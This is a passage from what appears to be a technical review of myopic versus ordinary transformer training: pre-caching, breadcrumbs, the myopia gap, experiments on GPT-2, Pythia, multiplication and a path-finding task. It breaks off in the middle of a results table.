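The scalar model from earlier shows how such a solution differs from the ordinary one. Its predictions were $\hat y_1 = \theta_1$ and $\hat y_2 = \theta_2 + \theta_1$, with targets 1 and 3, and the best shared weight under ordinary training was 1.4. For myopic training the relevant function is

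$$f(u, w) = \tfrac12(w - 1)^2 + \tfrac12(w + u - 3)^2 .$$

Its derivative with respect to $w$ is $2w + u - 4$. Setting $u = w = \theta$ gives $3\theta - 4$, which is zero at $\theta = 4/3$.

| training | $\theta$ | $\hat y_1$ (target 1) | $\hat y_2$ (target 3) | loss at position 1 | loss at position 2 | total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 1.400 | 1.400 | 2.800 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.100 |
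| myopic | 1.333 | 1.333 | 2.667 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.111 |

With a starting weight of 1 and a step size of 0.1, ordinary training moves the weight to 1.2, 1.3 and then 1.35, approaching 1.4. Myopic training moves it to 1.1, 1.17 and then 1.219, approaching 4/3. At 4/3 the two diagonal gradients are $+1/3$ and $-1/3$, so they cancel. The cross-position gradient there is $-1/3$, which would increase the weight further, but myopic training discards it.

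With untied weights, both procedures reach the exact fit, $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 2$, with zero loss, so nothing position 1 could do for position 2 would improve the result. The extra loss of 0.011 under tying therefore arises because two positions with different optimal values share one parameter, and the two procedures compromise differently between them. It is not caused by the myopic model failing to prepare a feature. The same effect can occur in comparisons of real models with tied weights.

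### Gap, bonus and malus

The myopia gap is the loss of the best myopic model minus the loss of the best ordinary model. It cannot be negative, and in the example with tied weights it is 0.011. Wu and colleagues formally state the breadcrumbs hypothesis as the claim that this gap is small, which means a model can do nearly as well as possible when each position is optimized only for its own prediction. The gap depends on both the architecture and the data, so a task could have a large gap for a shallow network and none for a deeper one.

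A small gap leaves open how much any particular model spends on the future. To see why, fix the myopic weights one position at a time, in the untied case. Let $V_i$ be the lowest total loss still achievable once positions 1 to $i$ have their myopic weights and the later positions are free to adapt. Then $V_0$ is the loss of the best ordinary model, $V_n$ is the loss of the myopic one, and the gap is

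$$V_n - V_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (V_i - V_{i-1}).$$

Making position $i$ myopic does not change the losses at earlier positions. It changes the loss at position $i$ by $c_i$ and the total loss at later positions by $d_i$, which Wu and colleagues call the myopia bonus and the myopia malus, respectively. The bonus is zero or negative because the myopic weights are the best ones for that position's own prediction. The malus is zero or positive because later positions can no longer use anything position $i$ would have prepared for them. The sum $c_i + d_i$ is always at least zero.

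The gap does not measure how much present accuracy the best ordinary model gives up for later accuracy. If the bonuses on some task add up to $-0.50$ and the maluses to $0.52$, the gap is 0.02 and the model gives up a great deal. If the bonuses add up to $-0.01$ and the maluses to $0.03$, the gap is still 0.02, but the model gives up almost nothing. The gap also does not rule out that a given model pre-caches on a task where it could have done equally well without pre-caching.

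Measuring the bonus exactly would take a separate optimisation for each position, and for a transformer each of these is a complete training run. Wu and colleagues therefore define a substitute, the local myopia bonus of a given model with weights $\theta^*$:

$$\hat c(\theta^*) = \max_{w}\, \big[f(\theta^*, \theta^*) - f(\theta^*, w)\big].$$

The local bonus is how much the present predictions could improve if the model kept its past hidden states but no longer had to produce anything for later positions. In the scalar example, the ordinary solution is $\theta^* = 1.4$. With the past weight fixed at 1.4, the best present weight is 1.3, which lowers the loss from 0.100 to 0.090, so the local bonus is 0.010.

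For a transformer, the researchers freeze a model from ordinary training and train a new one of the same design. The new model takes all its keys and values for earlier positions from the frozen one, both during training and in use. If the new model predicts much better than the frozen one, then preparing for later tokens was making the frozen model worse at predicting the next token. Monea and colleagues' architecture lowers the loss by separating the computations for prediction and memory, which suggests that combining them makes ordinary language models predict somewhat worse.

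The local bonus measures how much preparation worsens a model's present predictions, not how much preparation takes place. A model with spare capacity could pre-cache at every position without making its present predictions worse, and its local bonus would be zero.

### When myopic training converges

Ordinary gradient descent moves the weights in a direction that reduces the total loss. Myopic descent is not guaranteed to do so, because each step changes the weights at past and present positions, but its gradient includes only the effect of changing them at the present position. The terms left after removing the gradients from later losses are not, in general, the gradient of any single function. Conceivably, each update could move the solution further from the current weights.

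Wu and colleagues prove that it converges to a myopic solution, for some step size, if $f$ meets three conditions:

- It is strongly convex, so it curves upwards in every direction by at least a fixed amount.
- It is smooth, so its gradient never changes faster than a fixed rate.
- It is forward-biased. At equal past and present weights, the matrix $H_{ww}f + H_{uw}f$ is positive definite, and the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue stays below some number $\rho$.

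The two matrices in the last condition contain second derivatives. $H_{ww}f$ describes how the present gradient changes with the present weights, and $H_{uw}f$ describes how it changes with the past weights. Roughly, forward bias requires that the past weights not undo the effect of the present weights.

The proof compares one step taken from two different starting points. Because the past and present weights move together, the step multiplies the difference between the points by a matrix of the form $I - \eta\,(H_{ww}f + H_{uw}f)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Under forward bias and with a suitable $\eta$, this shrinks the difference by a factor of at least $1 - 1/\rho$, so repeated steps converge to a single point. The present gradient is zero there, and strong convexity makes the point a minimum over the present weights, which is the definition of a myopic solution.

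The scalar example satisfies all three conditions. Its second derivatives are $H_{uu} = 1$, $H_{uw} = 1$ and $H_{ww} = 2$. The matrix of second derivatives has eigenvalues of about 0.38 and 2.62, so $f$ is strongly convex and smooth. Forward bias holds because $H_{ww} + H_{uw} = 3$ is positive. A myopic step takes $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta(3\theta - 4)$, and repeated steps converge for any step size $\eta$ below 2/3. At $\eta = 1/3$, the first step reaches 4/3.

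Without forward bias, myopic training can diverge, as a small change to the example shows. Suppose position 2 subtracts three times the result from position 1, so that $\hat y_2 = \theta_2 - 3\theta_1$. The function is still strongly convex and smooth, but $H_{ww} + H_{uw}$ is now $2 - 3 = -1$. The myopic gradient is $-\theta - 4$, so a myopic solution exists at $\theta = -4$, but every step moves the weight away from it. A weight that starts at 1 grows without limit under myopic training, whereas ordinary training settles at $-1$.

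With untied weights, training can converge without forward bias. Position 1 depends on no other position, so it converges by itself. Once it has nearly stopped changing, position 2 can converge, and so on along the sequence. For tied weights, Wu and colleagues consider forward bias plausible in transformers, because the past enters only through attention, while the present also depends on the feed-forward blocks.

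The convexity condition is the main obstacle because a transformer's loss is not convex in its weights. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to any of the models in the experiments, though it does show that the procedure makes sense in a simple setting. In a transformer, myopic training could get stuck at a poor set of weights even if a much better myopic solution exists. The measured difference between the two trained models would then overstate the gap.

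### A value that is useful only later

Wu and colleagues wanted a task in which a specific computation never helps at the position that has the input for it. Each of their sequences has 64 positions. Position $n$ receives two numbers: $x_n$, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. All of these are independent of each other. The correct output is

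$$y_n = \begin{cases} x_n & \text{if } z_n = 0, \\[2pt] \displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) & \text{if } z_n = 1. \end{cases}$$

When $p$ is small, the model usually has to copy its current input and occasionally add up the sines of the previous ten inputs. In text prediction the target at each position is the next input. Here it isn't, but the definitions of myopia only require a loss at each position.

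The quantity to watch is $\sin(10x_n)$. It plays no part in $y_n$ and carries no information about it beyond what $x_n$ already provides. It does enter each of the next ten outputs, provided the switch is on there. Wu and colleagues compare two ways for a two-layer transformer to solve the task:

| | layer 1 computes | layer 2 attention reads | layer 2 feed-forward block computes |
|---|---|---|---|
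| pre-caching | $\sin(10x_n)$ | the ten stored sines | their sum, or a copy of $x_n$ |
| brute force | nothing | the ten raw inputs | ten sines and their sum, or a copy of $x_n$ |

With pre-caching, each position computes one sine, and the later position only has to add them. Attention is well suited to this because weighting the last ten positions equally gives the average of their sines, which is the sum divided by ten.

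With brute force, a single feed-forward block must compute a nonlinear function of all ten numbers. Wu and colleagues expect this to work much worse with the same number of weights, citing known error bounds that grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Those bounds cover functions in general, and a sum of ten separate sines is far easier than the worst case. But the model also has to keep the ten inputs separate before it can take their sines, which is hard because each attention head returns a single weighted average and the model has only two heads per layer.

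The model is a scaled-down version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with linear maps in place of the token vocabulary. It has two layers, hidden states of 128 numbers and feed-forward blocks with 512 units, for a total of about 400,000 weights. Wu and colleagues trained two models for each of four values of $p$, one ordinarily and one myopically, each on a single pass through 30 million sequences.

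### Sines in the hidden states

To see which algorithm the ordinary models had learned, the researchers fitted linear probes to predict $\sin(10x_n)$ and the sines of earlier inputs from the models' hidden states on 50,000 evaluation sequences.

The factor of 10 inside the sine keeps a linear probe from producing the answer itself. Between $x = -2$ and $x = 2$, the function $\sin(10x)$ goes through more than six full waves, so a straight line cannot follow it. For a standard normal $x$ and a factor $b$, the covariance of $x$ and $\sin(bx)$ is $b\,e^{-b^2/2}$ and the variance of $\sin(bx)$ is $\tfrac12(1 - e^{-2b^2})$. The correlation is therefore

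$$\frac{b\,e^{-b^2/2}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\,(1 - e^{-2b^2})}},$$

which is below $10^{-20}$ for $b = 10$. If a linear probe finds the sine in a hidden state, the transformer must have computed it.

| hidden state at position $n$ | what it correlates with | corresponding step of the pre-caching algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| before layer 1 | $x_n$ only | none yet |
| after layer 1 | $\sin(10x_n)$, but no sine of an earlier input | compute and store one sine |
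| after layer 2 | $\sin(10x_n)$ and the sines of all ten earlier inputs | read the stored sines and add them |

This matches the pre-caching algorithm step by step. The individual numbers in the hidden state after layer 2 also fit it. The sines of the ten earlier inputs all correlate with the same direction in the hidden state, as expected if that direction holds their sum. Each sine would account for only a tenth of that sum's variance, so a probe that used this direction alone could recover any single sine only weakly. The sine of the present input lies in a different direction. No layer follows that could use it, but it remains because each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it, and the output map doesn't use it.

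The correlations look different in the myopic models. Wu and colleagues suggest that these models may have learned a crude form of the brute-force algorithm.

### The losses

Training used the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. Copying $x_n$ is easy, so nearly all of the loss should come from positions where the target is a sum. These make up a fraction $p$ of all positions, so the table divides the loss by $p$ to make the rows comparable. A model that outputs zero at these positions and is correct everywhere else scores 1.26.

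| $p$ | share of stored sines that no later position needs | ordinary training | myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

Ordinary training reduces the loss by 92% to 99.8% compared with always answering zero. Myopic training reduces it by at most 23%, and not at all when $p = 1$.

The second column follows from the task. A stored sine goes unused if the switch is off at all of the next ten positions, which happens with probability $(1-p)^{10}$, or about 90% at $p = 0.01$. The probes still found the sine in the first hidden state of the model trained at this setting. A training batch of 512 sequences contains nearly 33,000 positions, of which only about 330 require a sum, but these were enough for the model to learn to compute a sine at every position.

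The same results show the weakness of the local myopia bonus. Losses can't be negative, so the bonus can't exceed a model's existing loss. At $p = 0.3$ the ordinary model's loss is about 0.0009 per position before dividing by $p$. Its local bonus per position can't exceed that, even though almost all of the model's success comes from pre-caching.

### Does the task require pre-caching?

Wu and colleagues conclude that the task has an inherently high myopia gap and that a transformer cannot do well on it without pre-caching. The losses in the table do not establish this, and their two algorithms leave out a way to solve the task without pre-caching.

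Layer 1 at position $n$ could attend to the previous position and compute $\sin(10x_{n-1})$ instead of $\sin(10x_n)$. This value is one of the ten terms in $y_n$, so it helps with the present prediction whenever the switch is on. Layer 2 could then attend to positions $n-9$ to $n$, which store $\sin(10x_{n-10})$ to $\sin(10x_{n-1})$, all ten terms of the sum. This takes the same work as the pre-caching algorithm, except that the model needs one more attention head to look back one step, and layer 1 has one available.

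At $p = 1$, every stored value in this solution is useful at the position that computes it, and later positions reuse it, which makes it a breadcrumb. If the feed-forward block could compute the sine exactly, these weights would have zero loss and satisfy the definition of a myopic solution, so the myopia gap would be zero. At lower values of $p$, the switch is often off, and the stored value is then useless at its own position. The shared weights can still compute it there, which would be circuit sharing and would not require any gradient from a later loss.

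Myopic training did not find this solution, or even a small part of it. At $p = 1$, a model that computed only $\sin(10x_{n-1})$ and output the result would reduce the loss from 1.26 to about 1.2, but the myopic model stayed at 1.26. Its failure at this setting is at least partly due to optimisation, and does not prove that the architecture has no better myopic solution.

A likely reason is that attention starts out spread over many positions. An average of stored sines correlates with the required sum even when it covers too many positions, so a partly learned pre-caching circuit already lowers the loss. The alternative circuit has to take the sine of a single earlier input. Because $\sin(10x)$ changes so quickly, the sine of an average of several inputs is useless, and the circuit starts to help only when attention is almost entirely on one position. If so, the cross-position gradients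 matter because they make the pre-caching solution easy to reach, even though the alternative would work just as well.

The probes give stronger evidence than the comparison of losses because their results do not depend on how well myopic training works. The ordinary models store $\sin(10x_n)$ at position $n$, where it cannot help with the current prediction, so neither the diagonal gradient at that position nor a breadcrumb can explain it. Circuit sharing could explain it only if layer 1 computed a sine for immediate use at other positions, but the first hidden state contains no sines of earlier inputs. The remaining explanation is the gradients from later losses. Wu and colleagues did not alter the stored sines to check that the model uses them, but it is hard to see how a two-layer model could bring the loss so close to zero without using them.

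Rofin and colleagues argue more generally that myopic training provides no signal for learning a feature unless it helps with the next prediction at some position. They also report that myopic models failed to learn a second toy task, which requires two layers of attention to work together.

So transformers can learn to pre-cache from cross-position gradients, even when the benefit is rare. How often they do so elsewhere depends on the data. The inputs here are independent random numbers, and the researchers chose the sine so that the useful feature would be unrelated to anything used for the present prediction. In text, features that help the present prediction can much more easily help later ones too, as breadcrumbs.

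The task also creates little conflict between predicting the current output and preparing for later ones. Copying $x_n$ takes hardly any capacity, so the model can compute a sine at every position and still copy accurately. Testing the trade-off that janus predicted would require a task in which current prediction and preparation compete for the same capacity.

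## Text and multiplication without later losses

Predicting the next token of a text takes far more capacity than copying a number. Wu and colleagues repeated their comparison of ordinary and myopic training on English text. They then repeated it on multiplication problems, where the model reads digits it can hardly predict and has to combine them later.

### GPT-2 from scratch

The main text experiment used the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of search queries and web passages. Each model started from random weights and trained for one pass over 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens, or about 294 million tokens.

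Besides the ordinary and myopic models, the researchers trained the model used to estimate the local myopia bonus. It gets its information about earlier positions from a frozen ordinary model. In a fourth model, they set the keys and values of all earlier positions to zero, so it could predict only from the current token and its position.

| model | past it can read | loss | average probability of the true next token |
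|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | its own | 3.28 | 3.8% |
| myopic | its own | 3.40 | 3.3% |
| locally myopic | the frozen ordinary model's | 3.26 | 3.8% |
| no past | none | 5.33 | 0.5% |

The last column is a geometric average, $e^{-\text{loss}}$.

The estimated myopia gap is $3.40 - 3.28 = 0.12$, so the myopic model gives the true next token about 11% less probability than the ordinary one. Context lowers the loss by 2.05 under ordinary training and by 1.93 under myopic training, so the myopic model keeps $1.93 / 2.05$, or about 94%, of the gain. Wu and colleagues conclude that small models like this one mostly rely on breadcrumbs.

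The 94% probably overstates the importance of breadcrumbs, because it includes everything a model can get from the earlier words themselves. Attention in the first layer reads the token embeddings before any position has computed anything, so a model could learn from these alone which words came before, even if earlier positions never produced a useful feature. None of the four models can read the earlier words without also reading the results of computation on them, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the 1.93 comes from the words and how much from the computation.

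The difference of 0.12 is small compared with the effect of removing the past altogether, but few changes to a language model have an effect that large. When Monea and colleagues increased their standard transformers from 53 million to 131 million parameters, the loss fell by 0.25. By this measure, the later losses help about half as much as more than doubling the model's size, though the comparison is rough because the texts and training lengths differ.

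The short training could bias the estimate in either direction. If myopic training converges more slowly, 0.12 overstates the gap, and the case for breadcrumbs is stronger than it looks. But 0.12 could also be too low, because the ordinary model may not have had time to develop slow-forming features that need later losses. GPT-2 was trained on only 2.4 tokens per parameter here, while a common rule of thumb for efficient training is about 20.

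The local myopia bonus is $3.28 - 3.26 = 0.02$, though it could be between 0.01 and 0.03 because the losses are rounded to two decimals. Preparing for later tokens apparently reduces this model's accuracy on the next token only slightly. Wu and colleagues suggest that a system could switch to a locally myopic model for especially important tokens or near the end of a text, where there is little future left to prepare for, but at this size the switch would barely lower the loss.

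The locally myopic model is more useful in a comparison with the myopic model. Both use their computation at each position only for the next token, but the locally myopic model uses earlier hidden states that later losses helped to shape, and its loss is 0.14 lower. This difference estimates what the later losses added to the hidden states more directly than the gap of 0.12 between the myopic and ordinary models, which is also affected by preparation slightly raising the ordinary model's loss. The 0.14 is not a pure measure either, because the locally myopic model uses two sets of weights, its own and the frozen model's.

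### Ahead at the start, behind later

Wu and colleagues moved a window along 100,000 tokens from PG-19, a collection of old books, and averaged the loss at each position in the window to see where in a text the difference arises. Both models do worse on books than on web passages. The overall loss is 4.67 for the ordinary model and 4.77 for the myopic one. This difference of 0.10 is close to the 0.12 on MS MARCO, so the change of text seems to matter little for the comparison.

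The myopic model predicts better than the ordinary model at the first few positions, but quickly falls behind as the text goes on. At the start there are almost no earlier positions to draw on, so the myopic model loses nothing if they haven't prepared for later predictions, and its weights serve only the next prediction. Later in the text, the ordinary model can use what its earlier positions prepared.

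We would expect this pattern if janus is right that a transformer gives up some accuracy now for accuracy later. But the scalar example had the same pattern even though no feature was missing there. Its two positions needed different values of a weight they had to share. Some of the difference between the GPT-2 models could come from the same kind of compromise.

The curves also suggest that the average gap depends on the length of the text. A 64-token window gives early positions a lot of weight, and the myopic model does well there. If the gap keeps growing beyond 64 tokens, the average gap on texts of normal length would be larger than 0.12.

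### Does the gap grow with model size?

A model as small as GPT-2 may lack the capacity to prepare much for later tokens, so Wu and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI. They trained eight sizes, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, each with both methods, on 10 million sequences of 64 tokens from the Pile.

From the 70-million-parameter model upwards, the difference in loss between the two methods grows with model size. Scores on standard language benchmarks show a similar pattern. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the larger models are "planning for the future" in a way that small models cannot.

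These models started from EleutherAI's finished checkpoints, rather than from random weights like the GPT-2 models, because there was too little data to train the larger ones from scratch. The checkpoints had already been through ordinary training on about 300 billion tokens, and the new training added 640 million, or about 0.2%. The two models of each size were identical at the first step, so the gap between them was zero, and the experiment measures how far they drift apart afterwards.

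This could make the estimate too low. The myopic model starts with every feature it learned from later losses, and it may keep many of them through a short run. In the scalar example, myopic training starting from the ordinary solution, $\theta = 1.4$, has a total loss of 0.101 after one step of size 0.1 and a final loss of 0.111. After one step, the gap from the ordinary solution's loss is less than a tenth of its final size.

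It could also make the estimate too high. Once the later losses no longer support a feature, updates for the present prediction can overwrite it. A good myopic model might compute something else instead, but learning to do so takes training. In the sum-of-sines task, myopic training never found such a replacement, although one probably exists within the same architecture. The measured gap would then include the damage to a working model that had too little training to recover.

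The second bias could produce the scaling result even if planning contributed nothing. A larger model has learned more from its 300 billion tokens, including circuits that depend on several layers working together, so it can lose more. It also has less new data per parameter to recover with, about a quarter of a token at 2.8 billion parameters. The measured gap might therefore grow with model size even if the best myopic model were equally close to the best ordinary one at every size.

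This is why slow convergence matters more here than in the GPT-2 experiment. A bias that inflates the gap strengthens the claim that GPT-2's gap is small, because the true gap would be even smaller. But a bias that inflates the gap more in larger models would undermine the claim that Pythia's gap grows with model size.

The training settings also changed with size:

| parameters | learning rate | sequences per batch | updates |
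|---|---|---|---|
| 14M and 31M | 0.0004 | 512 | 19,500 |
| 70M and 160M | 0.00012 | 512 | 19,500 |
| 410M | 0.00012 | 256 | 39,100 |
| 1B and 1.4B | 0.00012 | 128 | 78,100 |
| 2.8B | 0.00008 | 64 | 156,300 |

Both methods used the same settings at each size, so the gap at any one size is a fair comparison. Comparisons between sizes are less reliable because only three pairs of neighbouring sizes share all their settings. The learning rate falls by more than two thirds at 70 million parameters, where the gap starts to grow, and the largest model makes eight times as many updates as the 70-million-parameter model. More updates could move a myopic model further from its checkpoint, but they could also help it learn replacements.

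The short sequences, however, may hide part of the effect. EleutherAI had trained these models on sequences of 2,048 tokens. If larger models prepare for tokens hundreds of positions ahead, tests on 64-token sequences cannot detect it.

The result still deserves some weight. Each ordinary model went through the same extra training on the same short sequences, so the gap can't come from the new data or from the interruption of pretraining. The informal experiments by janus and colleagues also support the result. The later losses probably matter more in larger models, but the Pythia runs do not show how much more, or whether a large model trained without them from the start would be behind by the same amount.

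The obvious test is to train myopic and ordinary models from scratch at several sizes, with enough data for both. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published experiment of this kind with models larger than GPT-2, and no replication of the Pythia result. The closest studies from 2026 differ from this test in size or method. Rofin and colleagues trained myopic models from scratch and found a much larger gap, 0.76, but their models were tiny and trained on children's stories. Monea and colleagues pretrained models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, but kept all later losses. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a kind of "myopia" in models with 125 and 400 million parameters that comes from blocking gradients between layers, not between positions.

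Continuing the Pythia runs would be a check that takes less compute. If further myopic training shrank the gap at 2.8 billion parameters, part of the gap was damage that training could repair. If the gap kept growing, it was larger than the short runs showed.

### The size of the two gradients

EleutherAI also published checkpoints from throughout Pythia's pretraining. This allowed Wu and colleagues to measure the gradients of the 410-million-parameter model as it learned, without training anything themselves. At each checkpoint they computed the total gradient $g$ and the myopic gradient $g_{\text{now}}$, which contains only the diagonal terms. The difference, $g_{\text{later}} = g - g_{\text{now}}$, contains all the cross-position terms. They compared the lengths of the two parts and the angle $\varphi$ between them, which together determine the length of the total:

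$$\|g\|^2 = \|g_{\text{now}}\|^2 + \|g_{\text{later}}\|^2 + 2\,\|g_{\text{now}}\|\,\|g_{\text{later}}\| \cos\varphi .$$

If the angle is small, the later losses mostly push the weights in the same direction as the present losses do. At a right angle they push in a different direction, and at larger angles they work against the present predictions.

The myopic part was consistently longer than the later part. Wu and colleagues conclude from this that the effect on the immediate prediction dominates training.

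The length of each part of the gradient is a poor guide to what training produces, though. Suppose one part has length 1 but points in a random direction at each step, while the other has length 0.1 and always points the same way. After 100 steps of size 1, each part has moved the weights by about 10, because most of the random part's movements cancel. After 10,000 steps, the steady part has moved them ten times as far as the random part.

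Comparing the lengths of the two parts is also misleading near the end of training. At an exact solution the total gradient is zero, so the two parts have equal length and opposite directions, no matter how much each has contributed to the weights. In the scalar example they are $-1$ and $-1$ at the starting weight of 1, and $+0.2$ and $-0.2$ at the solution. Pythia's myopic part remains longer than the other part because real training never reaches such a point and estimates its gradients from small batches of text. The measurement shows that the present losses supply more of each individual update, but the later losses may still have built important features.

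### Multiplying numbers of up to eight digits

Multiplication gives a model a stronger reason to prepare. Wu and colleagues trained the same GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 10 million problems with up to eight digits per number. They wrote each digit as a separate token, with the last digit first, and added zeros to bring all numbers to the same length. With a length of three, $73 \times 45 = 3285$ becomes

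`3 7 0 * 5 4 0 = 5 8 2 3 0 0`

This order suits a model that writes one digit at a time, because it matches the order of long multiplication. Call the digits of the two numbers $a_0, a_1, \dots$ and $b_0, b_1, \dots$, starting with the last. Then

$$s_k = c_k + \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j, \qquad r_k = s_k \bmod 10, \qquad c_{k+1} = \lfloor s_k / 10 \rfloor ,$$

where $r_k$ is the digit to write, $c_k$ is the carry and $c_0 = 0$. In the example, $s_0 = 3 \cdot 5 = 15$, so the model writes 5 and carries 1. Next, $s_1 = 1 + 3\cdot 4 + 7 \cdot 5 = 48$, so it writes 8 and carries 4. For two eight-digit numbers, the longest of these sums has eight products and a carry.

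Myopic training gives a model almost no incentive to begin this work before the equals sign, because while the model reads the two numbers it is trained only to predict the next digit, which is random until the zeros begin. Once it starts writing the answer, it can use breadcrumbs, since the sum $s_k$ that gives the current digit also determines the carry for the next one. An ordinary model can start multiplying as soon as it reads the second number.

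An answer counts as correct only if every digit is right, and each combination of lengths has 1,024 test problems. Both models get at least 99% right if either number has at most three digits. The table shows some of the harder combinations.

| digits in first number | digits in second number | ordinary | myopic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
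| 6 | 5 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The gap is much clearer in multiplication than in text. On four-digit by eight-digit problems, one model is nearly always right and the other is usually wrong. On the hardest problems both models fail, so the gap disappears again.

The order of the numbers also matters, though Wu and colleagues do not discuss this. The ordinary model gets 99% right when a four-digit number comes before an eight-digit one, but only 51% when it comes after. A possible explanation is that the model multiplies the whole first number by each digit of the second as it reads that digit. A short first number would keep each product small, and a long second number would provide more positions for computing them. No one seems to have looked inside the models to check. The myopic model, whose training does not reward such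 preparation, does better with the eight-digit number first (41%) than with the four-digit number first (26%), for no obvious reason.

### Extra zeros as extra computation

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman had found in 2024 that transformers can learn to use meaningless filler tokens, such as rows of dots, for hidden computation. Wu and colleagues expected an ordinary model to use the zeros after each number in the same way. For a sharper test, they trained new models on numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to a length of either five or ten.

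Padding to ten adds five zeros after each number. The zeros contain no information about the problem, but each gives the model another position at which to compute. At the zeros after the second number, the model has read the whole problem but has not yet started writing the answer.

Computation on these zeros is unusually clear evidence of pre-caching because the next token is so easy to predict. After the fifth digit there is always another zero until the number reaches its full length, and then a multiplication or equals sign, so a model can predict the next token by counting positions. Partial products and carries do not help with this, so the diagonal gradient at these positions does not train the model to compute them, and they cannot be breadcrumbs. In ordinary text it is much harder to find a feature that is certainly useless for predicting the next token.

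Circuit sharing is still possible, because the weights trained to multiply at the positions where the model writes the answer also run on the zeros. But the myopic model also shares its weights across positions, so if circuit sharing were enough, extra zeros should help both models.

The extra padding helped only the ordinary model. With numbers padded to ten digits instead of five, it did better, getting 99% of five-by-five-digit problems right and scoring 1.00 on every shorter combination. The myopic model got much worse. The last column of the table adds the myopic model from the previous experiment, which was trained on numbers of up to eight digits.

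| digits | myopic, padded to 5 | myopic, padded to 10 | myopic, padded to 8, harder training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| 4 × 5 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| 5 × 4 | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| 5 × 5 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Wu and colleagues suggest that a longer input makes it harder for the myopic model's attention to find the relevant digits. The last column weakens this explanation, because the model there did about as well as the model with no extra zeros, or better, even though its input had three extra zeros after each five-digit number. Its different training set may have compensated for the longer input, or the model with padding to ten may have been an unlucky run. Repeated runs with different random starting weights would help to decide between these possibilities.

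The case for pre-caching requires only that extra zeros help a model trained with later losses and don't help one trained without them, regardless of why the myopic model got worse. The remaining weakness is that accuracy alone doesn't show where the ordinary model does its extra computation. Activation patching could test this directly by replacing the hidden states at the zeros with those from a different problem, leaving the hidden states at the digits alone, and checking whether the answer changes.

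## A path-finding task on which later losses fail to teach planning

On the multiplication problems, ordinary training taught a model to start working on the answer before writing it. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, by Bachmann and Nagarajan, introduces a task in which early work should matter even more, because the first choice in the answer depends on where the answer ends. Models with ordinary training never learn to do that work, even though gradients from the loss on every later answer token could reach the computation behind the first choice.

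### One choice, then edges to follow

The task uses a graph in which several arms of equal length leave one start node. The model reads the graph, the start node and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write the path from start to goal. A small instance has three arms:

```
      ┌── 31 ── 7 ─── 45
12 ───┼── 8 ─── 60 ── 22   (goal)
      └── 54 ── 19 ── 3
```

The prompt lists the edges in random order, each with the node nearer the start first, and then gives the start and the goal:

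`| 60 22 | 12 54 | 31 7 | 12 8 | 19 3 | 7 45 | 8 60 | 54 19 | 12 31 / 12 22 =`

The correct answer is `12 8 60 22`. Every graph has new random labels, and only the tokens of the answer have losses.

The only hard token is 8. One way to find it is to work backward from the goal, 22. The edge that ends in 22 begins with 60, and the edge that ends in 60 begins with 8. The model has to find 8 before it writes anything after 12. The remaining tokens involve no choice, since the only edge from 8 leads to 60 and the only edge from 60 leads to 22.

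Under teacher forcing, the model receives the true 8 as input when it predicts 60. It can predict every node after the first choice by searching the edge list for the node it just received and copying the node beside it. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from his trainer.

### What the shortcut does to the gradients

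Let $z$ be the scores that the model computes at position $j$, $p$ the resulting probabilities, and $e$ a vector with a 1 for the true next token and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is

$$\nabla_z \ell_j = p - e .$$

Every entry $\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$ in the triangle is this vector multiplied by derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights. When $p$ approaches $e$, the whole column for $\ell_j$ therefore shrinks, including the cross-position gradients. Suppose the model in the example has learned the shortcut well enough to give the right node a probability of 99.9%, but still guesses at the first choice:

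| latest input | true next node | its probability | loss | length of $p - e$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 1/3 | 1.10 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 60 | 0.999 | 0.001 | about 0.001 |
| 60 | 22 | 0.999 | 0.001 | about 0.001 |

The losses on 60 and 22 could have taught the model to work out the arm at the start node and store it for later positions. But the shortcut is much easier to learn, and once the model has learned it, these losses send back almost no gradient.

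Cross-position gradients still have some effect here. The prompt has no losses, so the model learns what to compute there from losses in the answer, either directly or through the shared weights. In the usual circuit for this kind of lookup, the model stores at each node in the edge list the node just before it, so that a later position can find the right edge. This prepares for later tokens, but it covers only one edge.

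The loss on the first choice remains large, but Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the model can't learn much from it because a partly correct solution doesn't lower the loss. Tracing an arm takes several lookups in a row, and one wrong lookup makes the final node arbitrary. If each of four steps had ten candidate operations, only one of the 10,000 combinations would lower the loss. They acknowledge that the search would be far shorter for a model biased towards repeating the same operation, as the correct solution does.

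### Three models at chance

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested three models: GPT-Mini, a 12-layer transformer trained from scratch; GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer transformer already pretrained on text; and Mamba, a recurrent architecture. They trained each model on 200,000 graphs of one size, with labels drawn from 100 numbers, and tested it on new graphs of the same size. The table shows how often each model got the whole path right. Sizes give the number of arms and the number of nodes per arm, counting the start node.

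| training | model | 2 × 5 | 2 × 20 | 5 × 5 | 10 × 5 | 20 × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
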